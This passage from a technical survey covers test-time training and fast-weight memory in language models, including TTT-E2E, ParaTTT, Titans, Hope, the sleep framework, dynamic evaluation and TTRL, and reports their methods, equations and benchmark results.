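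Taking gradient steps on the text at hand is an old idea called dynamic evaluation. Test-time training differs in its outer loop, which trains the starting weights so that the model predicts well after the updates. In a small experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed attention from a transformer, so that its only input was the current token and its only memory was its weights. Gradient steps during use helped only slightly when the model had been trained in the usual way, but when it had been trained to be updated, it did almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

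The largest models tested had 3 billion parameters. On texts of 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted the next token better than full attention did and read the text 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at exact recall. When the models had to find a number hidden in 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 86 percent of the time and TTT-E2E 5 percent, the same as a model with the sliding window and no weight updates. The updates captured something about the text that helps with prediction in general, but not a particular number. Training TTT-E2E was also 3.4 times slower than training full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length used for most training.

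TTT-E2E also learns from the text it generates, taking a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens as it would on a user's text. Tandon and colleagues tested this on continuations of 8,000 tokens and found the results reasonable, but they had not yet trained the models to follow instructions or reason at length, the tasks for which models generate the most text.

### ParaTTT: trained weights plus a change that starts at zero

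Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTTT*, write the fast weights as a sum that makes clear what lasts and what doesn't:

*W*ₜ = *W*₀ + Δ*W*ₜ.

The base *W*₀ comes from training and stays fixed. The change Δ*W* starts at zero in every sequence and holds everything the layer stores from the text. A LoRA adapter also adds a learned change to fixed weights. At each token, the layer first multiplies Δ*W* by a forgetting gate α, then takes a gradient step from *W*₀ + αΔ*W*. Because the gate scales only Δ*W*, the weights would drift back to *W*₀ if the gradient steps stopped and the gate stayed below 1. In Gated DeltaNet, the special case in which the inner model is a matrix with no trained base, they would decay to zero.

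ParaTTT's main contribution is faster training. With an inner network of two or more layers, each gradient depends on all the earlier updates, and processing tokens in blocks means computing most gradients at slightly outdated weights. ParaTTT starts with a guess at the gradients for the entire text, uses it to compute the weights for all tokens in parallel, and then computes better gradients from those weights. Two rounds are usually enough. A model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast with ParaTTT as with TTT-MLP, but only about a third as fast as with Gated DeltaNet.

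Loo and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, ParaTTT had a perplexity of 9.00, compared with 10.56 for Gated DeltaNet, whose memory is a matrix and so less expressive, and 10.91 for an ordinary transformer. On SWDE, which tests recall of facts from web pages, ParaTTT scored 62.8 percent and Gated DeltaNet 59.0, but the transformer, which uses attention to look things up, scored 75.3.

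ParaTTT uses the approximation when it processes a prompt and the exact token-by-token rule when it generates text. The same words can therefore produce slightly different weights depending on whether the user or the model wrote them, which matters to anyone who wants to reproduce a model's state. The two procedures agree closely on 512 tokens and less well on longer documents.

### Do these layers learn, or are they a kind of attention?

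The name "test-time training" implies that the inner model learns something from the text. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, dispute this for layers that train on keys and values. They argue that if such a layer worked by memorizing which value belongs to which key, better memorization should give better predictions. Several experiments they ran on LaCT suggest that it doesn't.

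Taking more gradient steps per update in a trained model lowered the inner loss but made the model's predictions worse. Models trained with updates that moved up the gradient, making the inner model worse at its training task, reached a perplexity of 16.19, slightly better than the normal 16.43. Replacing the query with the key gave a perplexity of 16.18, although this change should ruin a system that retrieves by matching queries to keys.

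Their explanation assumes that the last layer of the inner model is a plain matrix *W*, and that φ(*k*) is the earlier layers' output for a key *k*. Each gradient step then adds an outer product *g* φ(*k*)ᵀ to *W*, where *g* depends on the loss. After any number of steps, the output for a query *q* is the starting model's output plus the sum of all the *g*'s, each multiplied by the similarity between its φ(*k*) and φ(*q*). This is the formula for linear attention, with φ(*k*) as the key and *g* as the value. On this view, a model that steps in the wrong direction does just as well because the rest of the network learns to compensate for the reversed sign.

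Liu and colleagues then simplified LaCT step by step. Updating only the last layer of the inner model improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Removing everything else that distinguishes LaCT from linear attention raised it to 16.80, while the layer's speed rose from 4.3 million tokens per second to 125 million. Much of the added complexity in such layers therefore seems to bring little benefit, at least in these models.

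Hu (2026) replies in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* that the wrong-direction experiment can't show whether the layer has a memory. LaCT uses the same kind of loss as the plain write, so its updates never involve an error. Hu proves that, for such a loss, a model that climbs the gradient gives the same outputs at every step as one that descends it, if the signs of the last layer's starting weights and of the matrix that reads the result are reversed. Even a model that had memorized the text perfectly would therefore produce the same result in the experiment.

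With a squared error, the direction of the update does seem to matter. In a small classification task, models that Hu trained from scratch reached 79 percent accuracy with descent and 70 percent with ascent. Trained TTT-Linear models also depend on what they write to their fast weights. Hu altered these updates while two such models read 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. Stopping all updates raised perplexity from 12.8 to 54.2 in the smaller model and from 11.3 to 50.6 in the larger. Reversing them without retraining raised it to 2,596 and 1,530.

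Hu also found that removing the inner model's own prediction from the update, so that the layer no longer subtracts what it has already stored, raised perplexity by only about 3 percent. This suggests that the layers benefit mostly from storing new material rather than from correcting their errors. It doesn't rule out error correction, because the rest of the update still depends on the current weights, and testing on a novel doesn't show whether a model can replace an outdated fact.

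The experiment with extra gradient steps is weak evidence too. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the worse predictions to the mismatch between training and use, which would harm a real memory just as much. The swapped-query result is harder to explain away, and Hu doesn't try. It suggests that these layers don't look things up by matching a query to a stored key.

A layer can be linear attention and still learn, however. Linear attention is a fast-weight memory, and the 2022 paper on the dual form of neural networks rewrote ordinary trained layers as attention over their training examples in much the same way. If being able to write a layer as attention meant that it had learned nothing, ordinary training wouldn't count as learning either. The argument doesn't apply to TTT-E2E in any case, because its inner loop has no keys and values to associate. Tandon and colleagues hold that the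 popularity of key-value layers has led people to mistake test-time training for memorization, when its purpose is to generalize from the text.

A more practical difference is whether the updates depend on one another. In the simplified LaCT and in In-Place TTT, a layer's final weights are its starting weights plus a term for each token that doesn't depend on what the layer's memory already held. Someone with a record of the layer's inputs could therefore compute what one passage added to that layer and subtract it. With a squared error or several trainable layers, as in TTT-MLP and ParaTTT, each passage also changes every later update, and subtracting the passage's own contribution doesn't undo those changes.

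## Neural long-term memory: Titans and its successors

In a TTT layer, each token gets one gradient step, and nothing removes old information when the text moves on. In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) added momentum and a forgetting gate to such a layer and called the result a neural long-term memory. All three work at Google Research, where Behrouz and Mirrokni have since built two successors that add memories that update more slowly.

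### Surprise, momentum and forgetting

The memory is usually an MLP with weights *W*. As in a TTT layer, it learns to recall each token's value from its key, and the loss ℓ(*W*; *x*) for a token *x* is the squared error. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this loss "surprise". It is large when the memory returns a badly wrong value and zero when it returns the right one. A common word that any language model would have predicted can therefore still be surprising if the memory hasn't yet stored its value.

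Plain gradient descent uses each gradient only once. Titans also keeps a running total of past gradients, *m*, with one number for each weight:

*m*′ = μ*m* − η∇ℓ(*W*; *x*)

*W*′ = α*W* + *m*′.

The learning rate η determines how strongly the new token affects the update, μ determines how much earlier surprise carries over, and the forgetting gate α is the share of the old memory the layer keeps. (In the original notation, α is the share it forgets.) The slow weights compute all three from the current token, so a trained model can drop old surprise when the subject changes, or clear the memory.

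A memory with a single weight *w*, which multiplies the key, shows how the parts interact. Let *w* and *m* start at 0, with η = 0.25, μ = 0.5 and α = 0.9 throughout. The first token has key 1 and value 2. The memory returns 0, so the gradient is 2 × 1 × (0 − 2) = −4. Then

*m* = 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × (−4) = 1, and *w* = 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.

The second token has key 1 and value 1. The memory already returns 1, so the gradient is zero, but the weight changes anyway:

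*m* = 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 0.5, and *w* = 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.4.

Without momentum, the gate would have lowered *w* to 0.9. The carried-over term is the first token's gradient, so it moved the memory closer to the first token's value and away from the second's. Momentum therefore seems mainly to finish storing the surprising token, and later tokens enter the memory only through their own gradients. This effect is narrower than the one Behrouz and colleagues use to justify momentum, which they compare to people's tendency to remember the whole stretch of time around a surprising event. Momentum also makes *m* part of the layer's state, so resuming exactly where a model left off requires saving both *W* and *m*.

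The gate in Titans shrinks all of *W*, including the starting weights learned in training. If α stayed at 0.99, less than 1 percent of the starting weights' contribution would remain after 500 tokens. The gate in ParaTTT instead shrinks only the change since the start of the text.

Each part seems to help. In one long-context test, the memory without attention scored 92.7 percent. The score fell to 87.1 percent without momentum, to 85.6 without the gate, and to 85.3 when a single matrix replaced the network. Deeper memories predicted text better, but each additional layer slowed training.

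### Joining the memory to attention

Titans combines its memory with attention in three ways.

In "memory as a context" (MAC), the model splits the text into segments. It uses each segment to query the memory as it stood at the end of the previous segment, and places the results in front of the current segment like additional tokens. Attention then covers both, so the model can weight the old material by its relevance. The attention output updates the memory, so attention also filters what the memory stores.

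In "memory as a gate" (MAG), the memory and a sliding-window attention layer process the same input side by side, and a gate combines their outputs. In "memory as a layer" (MAL), the text passes through the memory first and then through attention. Most earlier hybrids stack their layers this way, but MAL did worst of the three on most tests. MAC and MAG were about equally good at ordinary language modeling, but MAC was better on long texts.

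All three designs have another component with a misleading name, "persistent memory", a set of vectors that the model learns in training and puts in front of every input. These vectors hold general knowledge about the task and stay fixed during use, so nothing from a user's session enters them. They persist only in the way slow weights do. The "long-term" memory does store what the user writes, but it is long-term only compared with the attention window. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) note in *Nested Learning* that what such a layer acquires from a context does not persist once the context is gone.

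### Results on long texts

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni trained models with 170 to 760 million parameters on 15 or 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. At the largest size, MAG had a perplexity of 18.6 on Wikipedia text, compared with 19.9 for a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention and 25.2 for a transformer. They then hid a pass key, a number or a word in texts of 16,000 tokens, four times the training length. The table gives the percentage of these items that each model found.

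| Model | Pass key | Number | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans (MAC) | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| Titans, memory only | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| TTT | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gap is impressive, but the comparison omits the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, two of the stronger rivals. *Nested Learning* compares a transformer with an attention-free version of Titans in a similar test at the same length. Titans found every pass key, while the transformer found 79.8 percent. But the transformer led by 94.2 percent to 75.4 when the models had to find a number, and by 61.4 to 8.2 when they had to return the value for one of many keys in the text. As with the other fixed-size memories, recall suffers when the text contains many similar items.

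On BABILong, a benchmark that scatters the facts needed for an answer across a very long document, a small MAC model beat GPT-4. It also beat a Llama model about 70 times its size, with 8 billion parameters and a search tool. However, the researchers had trained the small model on the benchmark's tasks, while GPT-4 had no such training. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues acknowledge that small models of this kind can do much worse without that training.

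*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt Titans from its description, because Google had released no code and the original paper left out details such as the number of attention heads. The rebuilt model was small and read text in chunks of 32 to 128 tokens. The memory consistently helped. In a test of film recommendations, for example, adding it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44. But splitting the input into chunks lowered the score by about as much as the memory raised it, and a standard recommendation model still did slightly better, with 0.45.

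Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory, on its own recall loss, for 50 passes over news articles. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. They suspect that the frozen layers, which still produce the same keys and values, can't use a memory that has changed while they haven't. If so, running a Titans memory for longer wouldn't be enough to make it store lasting knowledge. The experiment was too small to settle this for large models.

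### Surprise at the start of a text

Titans assumes that surprising tokens are the ones worth storing. SR-TTT, a small model that uses surprise to choose what to keep, provides some evidence against this. It adds a cache to a TTT-Linear model and saves tokens whose recall loss is above roughly the 95th percentile of recent losses, so that attention can look them up exactly. The first version of the paper reported that the cache improved retrieval by up to 23 percentage points.

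*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) retracted that result. An indexing error had let the model read each token of the answer just before predicting it, and the cache had given it access to later text. With both problems fixed, the model did not retrieve a complete eight-digit number in any trial, with or without the cache.

Swamynathan then checked which digits had reached the cache. They reached it 0 to 1 percent of the time when the number appeared a tenth of the way into the text, and 49 to 66 percent of the time when it appeared halfway through texts of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. At the start of a text, the fast weights haven't adapted to anything, so every token has a high loss and an important number doesn't stand out. The number stands out later because the memory has learned what the text is usually like.

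Besides the storage problem, the model could not identify which stored digit came first. Even when Swamynathan forced the digits into the cache, the model produced no complete number in 450 attempts and got at best 17 percent of individual digits right, compared with 10 percent by chance.

Swamynathan considers it plausible that Titans has the same bias towards later material, because a larger squared-error loss generally means a larger gradient, but did not test this. The bias may be milder in Titans. SR-TTT compares each token with its neighbors and either saves it or doesn't, whereas Titans has no such threshold and every token changes the weights. An early fact therefore gets a strong write because its gradient is large, but so does everything around it, and the gate and all later writes then weaken it.

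The published score for the MAC version of Titans, 95.2 percent, also makes a complete failure on early facts unlikely. If the hidden words were spread evenly over the text, a model that lost everything in the first tenth could score at most 90 percent. The memory-only version scored 80.6 percent, so it could have failed this way. Nobody seems to have published its results by position, and the SR-TTT model was small (15.8 million parameters) and was trained only once, so the size of the effect in Titans is unknown. But the cause applies to any memory of this type. Surprise depends on what the memory already holds, so the same sentence can leave a strong or a weak trace depending on what came before it.

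### Nested Learning and Hope

After training, an ordinary transformer updates its attention cache at every token but never updates its MLPs. *Nested Learning* treats these as the two ends of a range of update frequencies, where a component's frequency is the number of updates it makes per unit of time. On this view, training is also a way of reading a context, with the entire training set as the context. Context and weights are then the same kind of memory updated at different frequencies, and a designer can add memories that update at frequencies in between.

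Behrouz and colleagues use a continuum memory system, a chain of MLPs that update at different intervals. Each block adds up its gradients over a fixed number of tokens and then takes one step. Suppose one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, and a name appears at token 500. The fast block stores the name at token 1,000, but by token 9,000, eight more updates have partly overwritten it. At token 10,000, the slow block takes a step based on all 10,000 tokens, including the name, and doesn't change again until token 20,000. Information lost from one block may therefore remain in another.

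A low update frequency slows the rate at which new text displaces old text, but it doesn't by itself make a memory outlast the session. In one variant of the system, each faster block returns to a learned starting value when its context ends, as a TTT layer does. The operator's software determines whether the next session starts from the updated memory.

Hope, the model that Behrouz and colleagues built on this idea, combines a continuum memory system with a modified Titans. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) explain that Titans has only two levels of updates, since the memory changes during use but everything that controls it changes only in training. In Hope, the parts that compute the keys, the values, the learning rate and the forgetting gate are also memories that change as the model reads, and each generates its own training targets. An early passage can therefore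 change both what the model has stored and how it stores later passages.

Unconstrained updates can make a self-modifying model unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying part to images, describes this problem and limits the step size to address it.

With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training, Hope had a perplexity of 14.4 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.6 for Titans and 17.9 for a transformer. In the test with many keys, Hope scored 14.8 percent at 16,000 tokens, better than Titans at 8.2 percent but far below the transformer at 61.4 percent. A version of Hope with full attention in place of the modified Titans scored 60.8 percent, so the continuum memory made hardly any difference there. On BABILong, after training on the task, Hope and Titans were about equal up to a million tokens. Beyond that, Titans declined quickly, while Hope still did well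 at 10 million.

The experiments on learning several things in a row test the purpose of the design more directly. Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters by letting their existing MLPs update at different frequencies, and trained them on 15 billion more tokens. In one test, a model reads material on two languages it doesn't know, Manchu and then Kalamang, before translating from both into English. An ordinary model that had managed each language separately did almost as badly as it had without the material. Each additional memory level reduced this drop, and with three of them the converted model nearly matched the ordinary model's results on the separate languages. Making the slowest memory update more often lowered scores in other long-text tests, which fits the idea that slow updates help a memory keep what it has stored.

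Behrouz and colleagues don't consider catastrophic forgetting solved. They see forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some stored information to make room for more.

*Mela* (Chen, 2026) is a simpler version that attaches one fast and one slow memory to a transformer. The fast memory is meant to keep details and the slow one the gist. Mela models trained on texts of 4,000 tokens kept their performance on much longer ones, where ordinary transformers soon got worse.

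### The sleep framework

Hope's slower blocks learn while the model is reading, and their size is fixed. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds an offline phase in which the model takes in no new text and moves recent content into slower parameters. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, presents this as a way for models to keep learning new facts after deployment.

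A sleep phase begins when a fast block is due for an update that might erase what it holds. The system computes the block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet. It then adds a small trainable component, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the next slower block. The "teacher" is the model as it was, with its recent memories intact, and the "student" is a version with the fast block's new weights and the empty component. The system trains only that component, until the student's predictions match the teacher's. It uses text that the two versions generate, and rewards the student for continuing the teacher's sentences in a similar way. Finally, it applies the fast block's update, clears any components that earlier sleep phases added to that block, and switches the new one on. If the fast block updates every 1,000 tokens and the slower one every 10,000, ten sleep phases occur before the slower block's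 own update.

The second stage, "dreaming", trains the model on examples it writes itself. With a passage in its context, the model writes several sets of training material, and the system keeps those with the largest gradients along with a few random ones. The system then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set, and rewards the model for material that improved the copy's score on a task. This requires a scored task, which an ordinary conversation usually doesn't provide.

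Behrouz and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about passages they had studied but could no longer see. The model answered 31.9 percent correctly before studying and 33.4 percent after fine-tuning on a passage. With SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material, it answered 46.7 percent correctly. The full sleep method with four memory levels reached 48.9 percent, but this fell to 35.7 percent without dreaming, the step in which the model writes its own training examples. When the model studied 200 passages together, the full method scored 46.2 percent and SEAL 43.2 percent. Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning therefore came from the self-written examples, which SEAL already used, and less from moving memories between blocks.

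Other gains were smaller or less certain. On visual puzzles, the method succeeded 80 percent of the time and SEAL 72.5 percent, but with five attempts at each of eight puzzles, the difference was only three successes, 32 to 29. In a model with 8 billion parameters, memory consolidation raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 73.8 to 79.2 percent. Without the additional parameters, the score still reached 78.2 percent. Each training step used about four times as much compute as in ordinary fine-tuning, although fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores in mathematics.

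Other methods called "sleep" store their results in different places. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), a model pauses when its context reaches a set length, makes several extra passes to refine its fast weights, and then clears the key-value cache. This moves the content from one temporary store to another. In "sleep-time compute", a model uses idle time to write a summary for the user's next session, without changing any weights.

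Google's version is the one that turns recent content into slow parameters. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a model which keeps learning has waking and sleeping phases rather than separate training and testing phases. The new material stays in an identifiable component for a while. Because the older parameters stay frozen during consolidation, an operator could in principle switch off that component and lose only what it holds. This stops working once a later sleep phase transfers the component's contents to a still slower block and clears the component.

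## Dynamic evaluation: training the model's own weights while it answers

Dynamic evaluation continues a finished language model's ordinary training on the text it is processing, changing the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter. It needs no special component, unlike Titans and Hope, whose memories a developer has to build into the model and train. It also usually has no outer loop to prepare the model for the updates, as a TTT layer does. It therefore works with almost any model, but the updates store less than one might expect.

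### Predict, score, update

Mikolov and colleagues proposed dynamic evaluation for neural language models in 2010, with a gradient step after every word. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) was the first in-depth study of the method. In that paper's version, the model predicts a short segment of text, such as five words. The program records the loss, takes one gradient step on it, and moves on to the next segment with the new weights. Each segment is scored before the update, so the model is never scored on a segment it has already trained on. The method also works while a model is writing, and it makes patterns in the model's own output more likely to recur.

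Krause and colleagues added a pull back toward the original weights. If θ₀ stands for the weights from training and θ for the current ones, the update is

θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ + λ(θ₀ − θ).

Subtracting θ₀ from both sides shows what the last term does:

θ′ − θ₀ = (1 − λ)(θ − θ₀) − η∇ℓ.

The accumulated change shrinks by a fraction λ at every segment. With λ = 0.01, about 37 percent of an update remains after 100 segments. Like the gate in ParaTTT, this decay doesn't affect the trained weights. Krause and colleagues wanted recent text to count for more because a document's subject keeps changing. In their tests, updates without the decay lowered one model's perplexity from 85.6 to 75.6, and adding the decay lowered it only slightly further, to 74.8.

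The best model with updates reached a perplexity of 51.1 on a standard set of newspaper articles, compared with 57.7 without them. This network of 24 million parameters set a record in 2017, but the result is now only of historical interest. In an experiment that is more relevant today, a model trained on English Wikipedia text read European Parliament speeches in Spanish. Updating helped after a few hundred characters, and the advantage kept growing, whereas on English text it stopped growing after 2,000 to 3,000 characters. When the model then had to continue the Spanish text, the fixed version soon switched to English, while the updated version kept writing something like Spanish, with many invented words.

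The same group applied the method to transformers in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019). *Mind the Gap* (2021) used it to keep a model up to date. The model had trained on documents from before 2018 and then took gradient steps on test documents spanning two years, keeping each update for all the documents that followed.

Letting updates accumulate across documents can work less well than resetting the weights for each one. In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) tested models with up to a billion parameters on a sequence of 100 old books, 11.8 million tokens in all. Updating the weights throughout lowered the total loss by 1.3 percent, while still updating them but resetting them at the start of each book lowered it by 2.0 percent. Just after a new book began, the continuously updated model often did worse than one that had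 never been updated, because it had specialized in the previous books.

Rannen-Triki and colleagues also compared memory in weights with memory in the context. When the models had trained only on web pages, combining updates with an attention window of 512 tokens was a better use of computing time than combining them with a window of 2,048. After the models had trained on thousands of similar books, the longer window was better. Updates therefore seem most useful when the text is unlike the training data. The researchers expected weights to be good at storing style and topic, and the context to be better at details.

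### Training on the prompt or on worked examples

Later methods also train the model during use but change what it trains on. The simplest choice is the prompt itself. *ETT* (Zahirnia, Golpayegani and colleagues, 2025) splits a long prompt into 512-token pieces and trains the model on all of them ten times. The model then answers the question from its updated weights, and the program restores the original ones. On LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks, this raised the average score from 9.9 to 12.3 for GPT-Large and from 15.0 to 18.3 for Phi-2. Both are small, older models with short context windows.

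A prompt may also contain a few worked examples of a task, which make better training material because they include the right answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained on such examples from ARC, a collection of puzzles in which colored grids change according to a hidden rule. Each puzzle has two to seven examples of the rule and a new grid to apply it to. The program puts all but one of the examples in the context and trains the model to produce the answer to the remaining one. It repeats this for every example, in different orders and with the grids rotated, flipped or recolored, which yields up to 250 exercises per puzzle. The gradient steps change only a LoRA adapter made for that puzzle. The model then answers the real question with all the examples in its context.

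With this training, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 47.1 percent of the ARC puzzles, up from 18.3 percent. Part of the gain came from a vote among answers to rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 50.5 to 57.8 percent with ten examples per task and no vote. Most of that improvement depended on keeping the other examples in the context during training, since the model scored only 51.5 percent when it trained on each example alone. Sharing one adapter among all tasks raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard but lowered it on ARC, where the puzzles look alike and follow conflicting rules.

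Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, worked out the mathematics for a transformer with a single linear attention layer. One gradient step on the examples changes its weight matrix by an outer product, as a write to a fast-weight memory does. Suppose the inputs are lists of *d* numbers, with *n* examples in the context and *k* more to train on. In the simplest case, without noise, their results imply that the best step removes roughly this share of the error:

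*k*/(*k* + *d*) × (*d*/(*n* + *d*))².

More training examples increase the gain, and more examples in the context reduce it, because the model then has less to learn. If *n*, *k* and *d* are equal, the step removes one eighth of the error. In experiments with TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, this training cut the number of examples needed by a factor of three to five.

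### Training on the model's own majority answer

Often there are no worked examples. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, treats the model's most frequent answer to each problem as the correct one. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns it a reward. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and those that end in the most frequent answer get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The program updates the weights on 32 of the solutions and goes through the whole set of problems many times, so this is closer to studying an exam paper than to answering one request.

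Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7. As the model improves during training, its votes improve too, so it can exceed the accuracy of its original majority answers. In another experiment, a smaller model's average score ended up more than 20 points above what voting had achieved before training.

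At the start of the AIME experiment, the majority answer was right for only 37 percent of the problems, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when the majority answer is wrong but a reward based on it is correct. Suppose the right answer is 7, and out of ten solutions two say 3, one says 7 and the rest give seven different wrong answers. The vote picks 3, and the seven stray answers get no reward, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. But the update encourages only the two solutions that say 3, so the high reward accuracy explains less of the improvement than it seems to. The improvement presumably comes from problems where the majority is right.

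More voting doesn't help with the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, consider a question with two possible answers, which the model gets right with probability ρ. The chance that a vote among *m* attempts misses the answer the model favors is at most

exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²).

The majority answer from 65 attempts is wrong less than 1 percent of the time if the model is right on 70 percent of attempts, but more than 99 percent of the time if it is right on 30 percent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer is then rewarded and its share of the vote grows from round to round. The paper's remedy is to check answers with an outside tool.

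### What reading a document leaves in the weights

Most research on dynamic evaluation had measured only how well a model predicts text. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, October 2026) tested whether current models can also use what the updates store. In its deliberately simple method, the model reads 128 tokens at a time and can attend only to the last 2,048. After scoring each chunk, the program takes one gradient step on the last MLP matrix in each of the final quarter of the blocks. It resets these weights for each document. None of the models was trained for this.

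Loss fell by 5 to 8 percent in models with ordinary attention. Qwen3-1.7B improved on all 98 books. On 20 of them, Saka also let the unmodified model attend to the full 32,000 tokens, but its perplexity stayed at about 22. Updating the weights lowered it to 18.6.

Hybrid models with Gated DeltaNet layers gained less than 1 percent. Saka attributes this to their fast-weight matrices, which already adapt to the document and so leave little for a gradient step to add. This is plausible, but the ordinary and hybrid models come from different releases of the Qwen series and may differ in other ways.

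For the main test, Saka asked questions about long documents under three conditions. In the first two, the unmodified model had either the whole document or only its last 2,048 tokens in context. In the third, the model first updated its weights on the whole document and then answered with only the last 2,048 tokens in context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | Whole document | End only | End only, updated weights |
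|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RULER (16,000 tokens) | 81 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B, BABILong (16,000 tokens) | 39 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RULER (4,000 tokens) | 87 | 40 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, BABILong (16,000 tokens) | 67 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, topic of a court opinion | 65 | 40 | 40 |

The updates recovered none of the lost accuracy. The Qwen3-4B results are more informative, because the larger model is a hybrid and barely benefits from updates anyway. Saka concludes that the gradient steps shift a model toward a document's vocabulary and style, which helps it predict the next word but not find a particular fact.

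Saka then tried to store facts in the weights on purpose. A single gradient step on a fact had almost no effect. After 20 passes over each of 100 facts, Qwen3.8-27B recalled 30 percent of them when asked in the usual chat format, compared with 80 percent when the fact was in the prompt. The model had learned to complete text in the layout used for training, and it had trouble recalling the facts in any other format. When questions used that same plain layout, it answered 78 percent of rephrased questions correctly, compared with 53 percent in that layout with the fact in the prompt.

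Storing facts this way also made the model worse at mathematics. After Qwen3-4B stored 30 facts, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.5 to 48.5 percent. Much of the drop came from formatting, since the model often left out the marker that shows where the answer is. But even with more lenient scoring, its score fell from 86 to 72 percent. Training had changed the weights it updated by only about half a percent.

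The training target evidently matters more than how far the weights move. Saka gave Qwen3-8B a rule for sorting groups of three numbers. When the model trained on the text of the rule, it could recite the rule perfectly but sorted new cases no better than chance. Saka then had the model sort cases with the rule in its prompt, and trained an adapter to make the same judgments without the rule. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the adapted model scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 with the rule in the prompt. An earlier run that wrote such a rule into the MLP matrices changed the GSM8K score by at most 1.5 points.

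### Why other studies found gains

Saka's results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Krause and colleagues measured prediction, as did Rannen-Triki and colleagues, and prediction also improved in Saka's tests. Akyürek and colleagues trained on exercises in the same form as the final question and kept the examples in the context, so the weights had to learn how to apply a rule but did not have to store the examples. Their weak result from training on each example alone is consistent with this explanation. So is another of Saka's tests, in which training on four solved legal questions did not improve the model's accuracy on new ones.

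ETT is harder to reconcile, since it trains the model on the prompt and then tests it on questions about that prompt. It trains much more heavily, making ten passes over the text, whereas Saka's models took about 30 gradient steps on a 16,000-token document. It also starts from models that handle long texts very badly. GPT-Large improved most at completing code, from 9.1 to 25.0, while its score for finding a passage in English text stayed at about 3. That looks like Saka's pattern. Phi-2 is a partial exception, because it also improved on questions that combine several passages, rising from 12.3 to 18.3 on one such test. Heavy training on a prompt may therefore store some usable content, at least in a weak model.

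The other difference is the outer loop, the further training that teaches a model to use the changes to its weights. In-Place TTT changes the same kind of matrix as Saka's recipe, but it raised scores on RULER after such training. The results of TTT-E2E show, however, that this training doesn't guarantee exact recall.

### Gwern's case for updates that last

Nearly all these methods discard their updates after a document or task. In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) argues for keeping them. Gwern proposes giving each user a personal model, or "guardian angel", that learns to imitate their values, preferences and way of writing, and can then act on their behalf. Gwern calls today's fixed models "amnesiac" because a user's corrections never reach the weights, so an hour spent correcting one is wasted. A guardian angel would instead ask its user about anything unclear and train on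 the answer by dynamic evaluation, so that it need not repeat the mistake.

Gwern expects the backward pass to make dynamic evaluation more than three times as expensive as ordinary use, and suggests aiming for a system that costs over $1,000 a month. Restricting the updates would reduce the cost. Saka's recipe, which changes only the last blocks, took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as reading without updates. To counter catastrophic forgetting, Gwern proposes using large models and mixing a small share of older training data in with the new. Gwern considers drift in the model's values acceptable if it is too slow to matter much within a human lifetime, and relies on the user to correct it.

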